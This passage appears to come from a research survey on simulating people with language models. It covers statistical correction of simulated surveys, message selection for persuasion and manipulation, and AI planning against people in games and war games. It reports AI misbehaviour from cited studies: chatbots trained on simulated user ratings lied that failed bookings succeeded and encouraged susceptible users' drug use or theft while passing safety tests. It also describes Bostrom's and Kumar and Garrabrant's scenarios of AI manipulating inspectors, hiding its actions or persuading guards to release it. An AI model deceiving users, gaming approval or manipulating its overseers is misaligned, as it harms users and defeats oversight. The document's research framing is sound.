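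Suppose that a simulation of a large population finds 62 percent support for a policy. The researcher then asks 500 real people, chosen at random from the same population, and 52 percent support it. For these same 500 people, the simulation had predicted 60 percent. It was 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is

62 + (52 − 60) = 54 percent.

The estimate differs from the survey's 52 percent because the simulation suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many opponents. It predicted 60 percent support among these 500 people, compared with 62 percent in the whole population.

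How far to trust that hint depends on how well the simulation tells people apart. The general formula therefore includes a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1:

estimate = λ × (simulated average for everyone) + (human average − λ × simulated average for the same people).

In the example, this is 52 + 2λ, which gives 52 at a weight of 0, where the simulation has no effect, and 54 at a weight of 1.

We can work out the best weight by finding the one that makes the estimate least uncertain. Write σ for the standard deviation of people's answers, s for that of the simulated answers, and r for the correlation between a person's real answer and their simulated one. If the researcher simulates a very large number of people, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the n human respondents, and the variance of the estimate is

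(σ² − 2λrσs + λ²s²) ÷ n.

This is smallest when λ = rσ/s, where it equals

(1 − r²) × σ² ÷ n.

Without simulation, a survey's estimate has a variance of σ²/n, so adding the simulation multiplies the variance by 1 − r². With r = 0.5, this factor is 0.75, and 500 people with the simulation give as precise an estimate as 500 ÷ 0.75, or about 667, people without it.

| Correlation between simulated and real answers | What 500 people are worth |
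|---|---|
| 0.1 | 505 |
| 0.2 | 521 |
| 0.3 | 549 |
| 0.5 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 980 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 |

The factor depends only on how well the simulation tells people apart, which ordinary fine-tuning on human answers improves least. A simulation that is 30 points too high for everybody is as useful as one with the right average, and variance compression does little harm because the weight can stretch the answers. With the average correlation of 0.20 for Peng's digital twins, 500 respondents would be as informative as 521. With the 0.56 that Park's interview simulations reached on personality, they would be as informative as about 728, but the researcher would first have to interview everyone in the large simulated population.

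The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how much weight the researcher gives the simulated answers. If they get full weight and vary as much as the human answers, the corrected estimate is more precise than the human survey alone only when r is above 0.5. Below that, it is less precise.

### How much correction gains in practice

Krsteski and colleagues tested rectification on Americans' average daily calories, their standard of living compared with their parents', and their view of whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They used small models to simulate answers in four ways, then corrected the results with 100 human answers. The errors in the table are averages over the three questions, as a percentage of the true value.

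| Method of simulation | Error without correction | Error with correction | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic simulation | 56% | 4.3% | 3 to 6% |
| Personas written from earlier answers | 51% | 5.4% | 1 to 14% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier answers to the same survey | 35% | 2.8% | 1 to 3% |
| Fine-tuning on SubPOP | 86% | 3.5% | 1 to 2% |

Most of the large drop in error came from the 100 people's answers, which alone would have given an unbiased estimate. The best weights for the simulation averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the human answers. As the last column shows, adding the simulation made the estimates as precise as a survey of 114 people at best, and of fewer than 107 in most cases. When Krsteski and colleagues gave the simulation full weight, the estimates were less precise than the human survey in every case.

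Correcting with people's political party alone might have helped more than the simulations did. On the Supreme Court question, party had a correlation of 0.51 with people's answers. By the formula above, adjusted for the limited number of people in the study, correcting with party could have made 100 people worth about 128. The simulations, whose prompts included party, made them worth 101 to 103. A regression on the same personal data is therefore worth trying before correcting a survey with a language model. Larger models might do better than the small ones tested here.

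Researchers with a limited number of human answers also have to decide how to split them between fine-tuning a model and correcting its results, because answers used for training can't be used again to measure the model's error. With 1,000 answers about diet, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction, whereas the common practice is to use them all for fine-tuning.

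The same approach works for experiments. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes treating human participants as the standard and simulated answers as extra observations that may or may not be informative. Hullman and colleagues explain that researchers can use this design to choose the cheapest mix of human and simulated participants for the precision they need. For example, if human and simulated answers have a correlation of 0.5, 375 people and a large simulation give the same precision as 500 people alone.

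Van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, extend the method to randomised trials in which researchers have predictions for everyone but observe the outcome for only some. They prove that several versions give unbiased estimates of the average treatment effect even in small samples. The inflated effects that simulations usually produce don't bias these estimates, because the formula uses the human answers in each condition to measure and remove the inflation. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) recommends correction because it also avoids the weakness of the validate-then-simulate approach.

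Rectification corrects an average without changing the simulated answers, so the individual simulated people are no more realistic. A correction for the whole population can also make the estimate for a particular group worse. In the diet survey, it reduced the error for six of the seven groups that Krsteski and colleagues examined, but raised the error for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. A researcher studying women's diets needs enough women in the human sample to calculate a separate correction. Rectification also requires real answers to the question being studied, so it can't help with people nobody can survey or events that haven't happened yet.

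## Could simulated audiences make manipulation more effective?

Someone with a simulated audience could compare hundreds of versions of a message in an afternoon, without paying participants or anyone else finding out. A health agency could use this to find the clearest vaccination reminder, or a propagandist to find the most effective lie. Both can already test messages on real people, so the risk depends on how much simulation adds to what they can already do.

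### Ranking harmful posts

In their *Nature* study, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could be misused to pick out the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley reports that the model could help with this, even though it may refuse to write such posts itself.

A model that refuses to write the posts can still rank them, because they already exist and ranking them only requires predicting how readers will react. A health agency would want the same prediction to decide which false claims to answer first, so a developer who blocked the question would also block people trying to limit the damage.

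The posts came from a study of Facebook that Allen and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, the best predictor of a story's harmful influence was how strongly it implied that vaccines endanger health. Anyone who knows this could roughly rank the posts without a language model, so GPT-4 adds less than its success suggests. Simulated readers can help predict a post's persuasive influence, but its impact, as Allen and colleagues define it, also depends on how many people see it.

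### How much does it help to choose the best message?

We can estimate the benefit of selection with a short calculation. Suppose someone has n messages whose true effects vary around an average with standard deviation σ. A simulation gives each message a score, and the scores have a correlation of r with the true effects. If scores and effects follow a normal distribution, a message that scores z standard deviations above average has a true effect that is, on average, r × σ × z above the average effect. The sender picks the message with the highest score, so

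expected gain = r × σ × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws).

The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is expected to be 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the effects of 50 messages have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the correlation between predicted and actual effects (r) is 0.4, the message with the highest predicted effect will beat an average one by about 0.9 points. With perfect prediction, the difference would be 2.25 points.

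| Number of messages | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.4 | Gain with perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 points | 0.47 points | 1.16 points |
| 50 | 0.45 points | 0.90 points | 2.25 points |
| 500 | 0.61 points | 1.21 points | 3.04 points |

Doubling the correlation doubles the gain, while going from 50 messages to 500 increases the gain by only about a third. A language model can write 500 messages almost for free, but the extra messages help much less than better predictions would.

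Simulations that inflate effect sizes are just as useful for choosing the most manipulative message, as long as the inflation doesn't change how the messages rank. The same inflation makes simulated effects unsuitable for policy estimates.

The value of 0.4 is an assumption. GPT-4's correlation with real effects was much higher across the 70 unrelated experiments, but a propagandist compares messages on one subject, and the megastudies suggest that those effects are harder to predict. The formula also assumes that the messages' effects are independent of one another and that the simulation is as accurate for extreme messages as for ordinary ones. The effects of fifty rewordings of one argument would have a much smaller spread than 1 point, and the gain would shrink in proportion.

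If a million people saw the chosen message, a gain of 0.9 percentage points would mean it changed about 9,000 more minds than an average message. That could matter in a close election, but it is a small share of the audience, and many of the 9,000 would probably change back.

### Compared with testing on real people

Suppose the sender tests the 50 messages on real people instead, showing each message to m of them. If their opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, chance adds an error with a variance of 625/m to each message's average. With the same 1-point spread of true effects, the correlation between measured and true effects is

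1 ÷ √(1 + 625/m).

This reaches 0.4 when m is about 119. Under these assumptions, the simulation is as informative as a test on roughly 6,000 people. Asking participants for their opinion before the message as well as after it would reduce the number needed.

For a small group with little money, 6,000 free participants are an advantage. A large advertiser or a social media company can do much better by testing messages on its own audience. With about 1,100 people per message, or 56,000 in all, the correlation would be 0.8 and the gain twice as large. Simulation helps most when people can't afford a large test or don't want to leave evidence of one. Someone with a moderate budget could also use it to shorten a long list of messages, then test only the remaining ones on people.

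Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried a similar kind of selection on real people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their three experiments included 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their opinion on a political issue. In some conversations, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This selection increased the change of opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale when open-weight Llama models wrote the replies, but by only about 0.63 points with commercial models such as GPT-4o.

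Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were more alike (a smaller σ in the formula), which left less variety to choose from. Post-training that narrows a model's answers may therefore limit this method too.

The model that chose the replies had learned from 56,283 conversations with real people. The 2.32 points are what someone with that much data can achieve, and a model that only imagines an audience would probably choose less well. A company that runs a popular chatbot is better placed to collect such data than an outsider.

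### Does it help to tailor messages to each person?

Much of the public worry about AI persuasion is about giving each person a different message, often called microtargeting, rather than choosing one message that works well on everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues found that microtargeting added little.

The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, the prompt included the participant's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. In the other two, they trained the persuading model, or the model that selected its replies, on this information and nine demographic and political facts about the participant. On average, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points, and no version added more than 1 point.

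| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Selecting replies by predicted persuasion, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Selecting replies by predicted persuasion, Llama models | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a message it wrote | 2.94 |
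| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.50 |

In these conversations, even a model that started with no information about the participant read their objections and could answer them. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of knowing something about the person in advance. Personal data might matter more for a single advertisement, where the sender gets no reply.

Other researchers have found larger effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four studies by Matz and colleagues with 1,788 participants, in which personalised messages from ChatGPT about exercise, the environment and charity were significantly more influential than generic ones. It also describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, the odds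 that the opponent would come to agree more were 81.2 percent higher than in a debate between two people. If half the people who debated a human came to agree more, about 64 percent of those who debated GPT-4 with this information would do so. But the experiment can't show how much the information contributed, because this comparison also replaces a human with GPT-4.

Some of the disagreement may arise because studies measure different outcomes. People can rate a personalised message as more persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies of conversations about charity in which changing the model's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy, but not consistently donations. Asking simulated readers how moving they find a message could be misleading for the same reason. There is also less evidence on personalisation than the public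 debate suggests, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies used the same messages for everybody.

Newer results also suggest that tailoring messages has a small effect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares the tactics that models used in political conversations. Tailoring was associated with slightly more persuasion, but the association for calls to action was more than four times as large. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion, which seems to contradict Hackenburg's result for facts and evidence. Hackenburg's evidence is stronger on that point because the researchers assigned tactics at random, whereas a model that chooses its own tactics may use more evidence with people who are harder to persuade.

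### Tailoring needs the predictions that simulations get wrong

To tailor a message, the sender has to know how its effect differs between groups. Simulations reproduce these differences, called interactions, less reliably than main effects. They also misjudge the opinions of many groups.

The selection formula can be extended to show how much this matters. Divide a message's effect on a group into its effect on everyone, with a spread of 1 point, and a departure specific to the group, with a spread of 0.5 points. Suppose the simulation's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the first part and 0.2 with the second. The predictable parts then have spreads of 0.4 and 0.1 points. If they are independent, their combined spread is

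√(0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.41 points.

Choosing the best of 50 messages separately for each group would gain 2.25 × 0.41, or about 0.93 points, compared with 0.90 for sending everybody the same message. Even with perfect prediction of both parts, separate choices would raise the gain only from 2.25 to 2.51 points. Tailoring could achieve more if the sender wrote new messages for each group, because the effects of those messages might differ more between groups than the effects of 50 general messages do.

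New messages can also do worse than generic ones if they are personalised for the wrong kind of person. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in two studies of donation appeals. Correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. The researchers think this is because the people who wrote the second study's appeals addressed their own demographic group, while those in the first had to address several.

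Suppose an appeal that fits its reader gains 0.5 points over a generic one, and an appeal that does not fit loses 1 point. Tailoring then beats the generic appeal on average only if more than two-thirds of readers get an appeal that fits them. A simulation that stereotypes a group will tend to produce appeals that fit the stereotype and put off the many members who don't match it. Digital twins might do better, but they need rich data about each person, and in Peng's study even 500 answers per person did little to help the model predict their responses to new questions.

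### Training a model on simulated users

A developer can also train a chatbot by rewarding it for replies that simulated people like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that a model trained this way can learn to manipulate people even when nobody wants it to.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The model held short conversations with simulated users, who rated each conversation good or bad. The researchers then trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process several times. In one setting, users asked for advice about a harmful habit. In another, they asked for help with a booking, unable to see that it had failed for technical reasons.

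When all the users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users to take drugs or steal if that was what they wanted to hear, and it told users that failed bookings had succeeded. The largest Gemma-2 model, with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

The researchers then made only some of the users in the therapy setting susceptible. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while continuing to give everyone else good advice. Treating the two groups differently earns the model the highest ratings, because only the susceptible users prefer encouragement to discouragement.

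Such a model is hard to detect. With 2 percent of users susceptible, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this had little effect on the behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of making one, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

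These users were simulated, and the researchers had written the susceptibility into their profiles. The model learned what pleases a simulated gullible person, which may not work on a real one. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users could plausibly reward harmful replies, and that this is enough. They also point to an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. That makes the general mechanism credible, but it remains unproven that training on simulated users alone would produce a model that manipulates real people well.

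### Synthetic voters in political campaigns

Political campaigns are openly interested in simulated audiences. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) described the appeal of simulated focus groups shortly before the American midterm elections. A human focus group brings together six to ten people for up to two hours, and a campaign usually needs several, whereas it can use a simulated group the morning after a debate.

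In *Marginal Moments*, the polling company Ipsos describes a trial of AI personas during the 2024 British general election. After reading statements from local candidates, four in five personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not previously supported. Few real voters change party that easily, so this looks like another case of inflated effect sizes. Summaries of the television debates had little effect on the personas. Ipsos warned that personas can't fully reproduce human decisions and recommended them mainly for early creative work.

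Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, propose rules for when a party should use simulated focus groups. They start with the group's purpose. A party that wants to learn how people form political views by talking to each other needs a human group, they say, because simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority views.

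Whether a political party should use simulated voters to compare messages depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how closely the simulated voters are based on real data. Personas made up by a model are acceptable for internal brainstorming. Decisions with greater consequences need simulated populations that match real statistics, or simulated twins of real people. For the most serious decisions, the party should also confirm the result with real voters. Novelli told Karpas that a party should not rely on a simulated group to decide whether to enter an alliance.

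Novelli and colleagues also warn of "results shopping", in which a faction repeats a simulation until it gets the answer it wants. Simulated groups make this easier because another run costs little. The party may deceive itself before it persuades anyone else. Allen Porter makes a related point in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), a column for the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*. He argues that the danger comes from answers that sound reasonable, and that obviously absurd ones would do little harm.

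Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, raises a different worry in her interview with Karpas. Politicians help decide what the public thinks about. If they rely on a model to tell them what the public believes and repeat its answers in speeches, those answers could influence actual public opinion. This could happen even if no one intends to manipulate the public, and even if the simulation's advice is bad.

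### Safeguards and their limits

Developers have concentrated on stopping models from writing harmful messages, with mixed success. Modi and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 study in which ChatGPT, Copilot, Bard and HuggingChat frequently wrote health disinformation on request, while Claude 2 refused every time. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

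An accuracy rule should also weaken political persuasion, since the methods that made Hackenburg's models more persuasive made them less accurate. But neither refusals nor accuracy rules address the use of models to select messages. A model can rank false posts without saying anything false itself, and some harmful posts contain no false statement. Bickley therefore argues for protections against using AI to rank, optimise or target harmful messages. A developer would have to judge such requests by context and scale, for example by looking for accounts that compare thousands of anti-vaccine posts, and would sometimes wrongly block a health researcher.

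Developers' safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would require extra precautions, differ on manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, leaving it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. DeepMind's threshold covers models that could cause severe harm by substantially changing the beliefs and behaviour of people who interact with them in high-stakes situations. A model that ranks posts for a propagandist never interacts with the readers, so a test based on persuasive conversations would miss this use.

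Other measures protect the audience. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning made people more resistant to a model trying to change their political views. Disclosure can help too. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites evidence that people often fail to notice personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's replies, but trust the replies less when the advertisements are labelled. These measures depend on people knowing they are dealing with AI, and a post that a human wrote and a simulation selected would carry no such label.

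The law has a similar gap. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) refers to the European Union's 2024 regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, whose targeting rules apply when a campaign uses personal data to decide who sees an advertisement. Those rules don't cover a campaign that tests slogans on simulated voters and then shows the winning slogan to everyone.

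Developers also can't monitor models that people run on their own computers. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that several open-weight models predicted experimental results well, so restricting commercial services would not keep this ability from a determined user. Social media companies can still limit how many people see a harmful post, regardless of how the sender chose it.

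## Could an AI system use models of people to plan against them?

Choosing the most persuasive of 50 messages is a simple form of planning. In general, a planner chooses the action with the best expected result under a prediction of how somebody will respond. Write P(r | a) for the predicted probability of response r to action a, and U(a, r) for the value of the outcome to the planner. The planner then chooses the action that maximises

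Σ P(r | a) × U(a, r), summed over all responses r.

To plan around people, a planner has to predict how they will react to its actions, as in a simulated experiment. A teacher does this when choosing the explanation a pupil is most likely to follow. This becomes planning against a person when the planner's aims conflict with theirs.

### A game of hide-and-seek

Suppose a hider can choose between two places, A and B, and the seeker can look in only one. If the seeker looks in A 70 percent of the time, hiding in B succeeds 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for hiding at random.

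The hider only needs to know which place the seeker prefers. A hider who believes the seeker looks in A 55 percent of the time, or 95 percent, will still choose B and do as well as one who knows the exact figure. But if the hider has the preference backwards and the seeker looks in B 70 percent of the time, hiding there succeeds only 30 percent of the time. A seeker who notices that the hider always chooses B can also start looking there every time, and the hider's success falls to zero. Random hiding succeeds half the time whatever the seeker does, so a hider who acts on a prediction gives up that guaranteed rate for a chance of doing better and a risk of doing worse.

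The value of knowing an individual seeker depends on how seekers differ from one another.

| Seekers | Success if the hider knows only the group's overall tendency | Success if the hider knows each seeker's habits |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone looks in A 70% of the time | 70% | 70% |
| 70% always look in A, and 30% always look in B | 70% | 100% |
| Half always look in A, and half always look in B | 50% | 100% |

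When a seeker has a fixed habit, the hider can learn it from a single round. Over ten rounds against someone from the second group, the hider succeeds 70 percent of the time in the first round and every time after that, for an average of 97 percent. But if the game ends when the seeker finds the hider, three in ten hiders lose in the first round. Feedback can replace knowledge of the individual only when the planner can recover from a few early mistakes.

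### Two demonstrations from before current models

Researchers built systems that planned with a model of human behaviour before today's language models existed. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a small neural network on records of people performing a task, so that it could predict a person's next choice from the earlier ones. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first network's choices towards a chosen goal, and tested the adversary on new people. They trained it against the first network because it needed a huge number of practice games, which would have taken far too long with people.

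In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would earn a reward. It tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the target 70 percent of the time. The adversary typically rewarded the target early. Once a person had settled on it, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so people never saw most of those rewards.

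The adversary's success depended on having a model of people specifically. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a standard learning algorithm, without using human data. It achieved 73 percent against that algorithm but only 58 percent against the network that imitated people.

In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared, relying only on group tendencies because it received no information about how each person was doing. It still gained a small advantage, with people making an average of 11.7 errors in 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

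The third task was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest some of them. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible returned a lot at first, which encouraged larger investments. It then returned less and less, until it returned nothing in the last round. Another adversary, trained to make both players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap in earnings. The same method can help people or exploit them, depending on the goal.

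Dezfouli and colleagues also note that the network learned from people playing normally, so its predictions could be poor if an adversary pushes people into situations the data do not cover. The tasks were short, with very small payments, so people had little reason to suspect or resist an opponent.

Cicero, a system that Meta presented in 2022, planned in a much richer setting. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. A player needs allies, so a system that learns only by playing against copies of itself can end up with habits that human players don't understand or trust. Cicero therefore looked for moves that were both strong and close to what a person might do. For a probability π(a) of choosing each move a, its planning method maximises

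Σ π(a) u(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a) / τ(a)].

Here u(a) is the expected value of the move, τ(a) is the probability that a human player would choose it, and λ sets the penalty for departing from human play. The formula has the same form as the one for post-training, so its solution does too, with π(a) proportional to τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose move X 80 percent of the time and move Y 20 percent, and Y is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the planner stays close to human habit and chooses Y 22 percent of the time. With λ = 0.1, it chooses Y 40 percent of the time, and with λ = 0.01, it almost always chooses Y.

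A planner can use the same formula to predict the other players by assuming that they mostly follow human habits but lean towards good moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested this method on a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. With λ = 0.1, the method predicted human moves as accurately as a network trained only to imitate people, and it played much better.

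Meta's researchers reported in *Science* that over 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game. A related system, Diplodocus, played without negotiating. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 200-game tournament between two versions of Diplodocus and 62 people. Both versions averaged higher scores than every human who played more than two games.

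These scores depend on both prediction and other strengths, such as calculating the consequences of many possible moves, so they don't measure how much the model of human play contributed. The game also has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the developers had records of many human games to learn from. A planner dealing with people outside a game usually lacks all three.

### Why might modelling people make an AI system more dangerous?

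In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed strategising and social manipulation among the abilities that could make an AI system far more powerful than people. A system that strategises well could pursue distant goals despite intelligent opposition. One that manipulates people well could get them to supply what it lacks, such as money or access to computers, or, if it were isolated, persuade its guards to let it out. The argument applies to a system whose goals conflict with ours and whose abilities greatly exceed our own, but it doesn't show that any particular system will have such goals.

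Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue that information about people makes a system riskier even if its developers intend it for a harmless task. Their example is a system that designs public transport for a new city, where people inspect the design before anything is built. If the system has a lot of information about transport and little about people, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. But a system that can also predict what inspectors approve of may produce a bad design that looks good to them.

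Suppose 10 of 100 designs are good, and the inspectors approve all of them. If they also approve 9 of the 90 bad designs, just over half of the approved designs are good. But if the system has learned what the inspectors like, and they approve 45 of the bad designs, only 10 of the 55 approved designs are good. The inspectors are no less competent, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that the exam no longer measures what the student knows.

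Their second argument is about mistakes in building the system. A faulty system that knows little about people may fail in ways that have nothing to do with them, but one with a good psychological model could hide what it is doing, anticipate what its supervisors will overlook, or manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that models people accurately is only a small step from one that manipulates them. They also mention that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, a danger Bostrom calls mind crime.

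Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more research on safe systems that do not model people, but they acknowledged serious difficulties. Even a transport network has to suit its passengers, and it is hard to specify exactly what we want from a system that knows nothing about us. Human supervision also makes it harder to avoid modelling people, because a system that learns from people's feedback learns about those people.

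Kumar and Garrabrant noted that a system trained on human text was much more likely to develop models of people than one trained in an artificial world. Developers have since trained today's leading systems on enormous amounts of human text, so avoiding human models is no longer realistic for those systems. The worry about inspections still applies, however. For example, Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings, and standard safety tests missed the chatbots' harmful advice.

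### How predictable are people's lives?

The danger also depends on how well anyone can predict people. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict what would happen to American families. Researchers had data on 4,242 families from a child's birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables for each family from sources including interviews, tests and home visits. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and could learn from the outcomes of half the families.

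The organisers scored the 160 teams' predictions for other families by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of predicting the average for everyone).

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is about 11 percent smaller than it would be from predicting the average, and at 0.05 it is about 3 percent smaller. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the best team.

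The weak results do not seem to come from poor methods. The teams used many different techniques, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. Better data might help, but predictions of Americans' later lives have improved only slowly as language models have grown, which suggests that more computing power alone won't help much. Salganik and colleagues warn that their result covers only six outcomes in one study, and that predictability could differ elsewhere.

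Planning against someone can be easier than this. The challenge required predicting events years ahead, with no chance to influence them or correct a mistake, whereas the adversary in Dezfouli's experiments had to predict only the next choice and could see the result. A score of 0.2 also corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, which is too weak to predict a particular child's future but would help someone choose targets from a long list.

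Rare responses are also hard to predict. In the challenge, errors were large for families that experienced an eviction or a layoff, because most families did not. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 employees would agree to break a security rule for a stranger. A model identifies 9 of these 10, but also wrongly selects 5 percent of the others, about 500 people. Fewer than 2 percent of the people it selects would agree. This list would be nearly useless to a planner who must avoid even one report to the security team, though very useful to one who can approach 500 people without consequences.

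Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the challenge paper with many others, and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will overcome such limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit on these tasks, because so much depends on chance.

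If they are right, no planner can foresee human behaviour in detail, however intelligent it is. Less detailed predictions could still be used to cause harm. A hider with a 70 percent chance of success has a valuable advantage, and an AI system that is only as good as a trained forecaster could apply that skill to millions of people at once.

### War games with human experts

Military planners use war games to explore how opponents might act. Players take the roles of governments or commanders in a fictional crisis and decide what to do. If a language model could play a foreign government realistically, planners could run thousands of games instead of a few.

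*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) directly compared language models with human experts in a wargame. The researchers split 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or research into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. In the second part of the game, the teams had to plan a response after an AI-controlled American weapon killed members of China's maritime militia. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate such teams, including their members' discussions.

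The two parts offered 21 possible actions, from diplomacy to military strikes. For 16 of them, GPT-3.5's choices did not differ significantly from those of the human teams, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, however, the test could have missed real differences. The models also differed from people on important choices. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon select targets, while all three models more often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels.

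Most teams of every kind acted aggressively in the second part, even when they had shown restraint in the first. Early restraint made later aggression less likely, more so for the human teams and GPT-4 than for the other two models.

| Teams | Chance of an aggressive second move after an aggressive first move | Chance after a restrained first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
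| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

GPT-4 came closest, and its 73 percent is within the margin of error of the human figure.

When the models simulated a team, describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference to what the team did. The members also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to. A planner who relied on these simulations would expect a cautious government and a reckless one to act the same way.

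However, the war game by Lamparth and colleagues tested only whether models can play people, and predicting people is a different task. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of economic games, newer models described the distribution of human moves far better than they imitated it. Models might also predict a human team's decision better than they simulate its meeting, so the war game may understate what a planner could do with such a model.

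### Opponents who change their behaviour

Later war games used stronger models but usually had no human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Every turn, each model predicted its opponent's next action before choosing its own. Payne scored the actions on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. On average, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

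Forecasts could fail badly when an opponent changed its behaviour. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the four games without a deadline and lost them all, but in the eight games with a deadline it escalated sharply when it faced defeat, and won six. In one of these, Claude was close to victory a turn before the deadline and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might conceal a real attack, but still predicted something milder.

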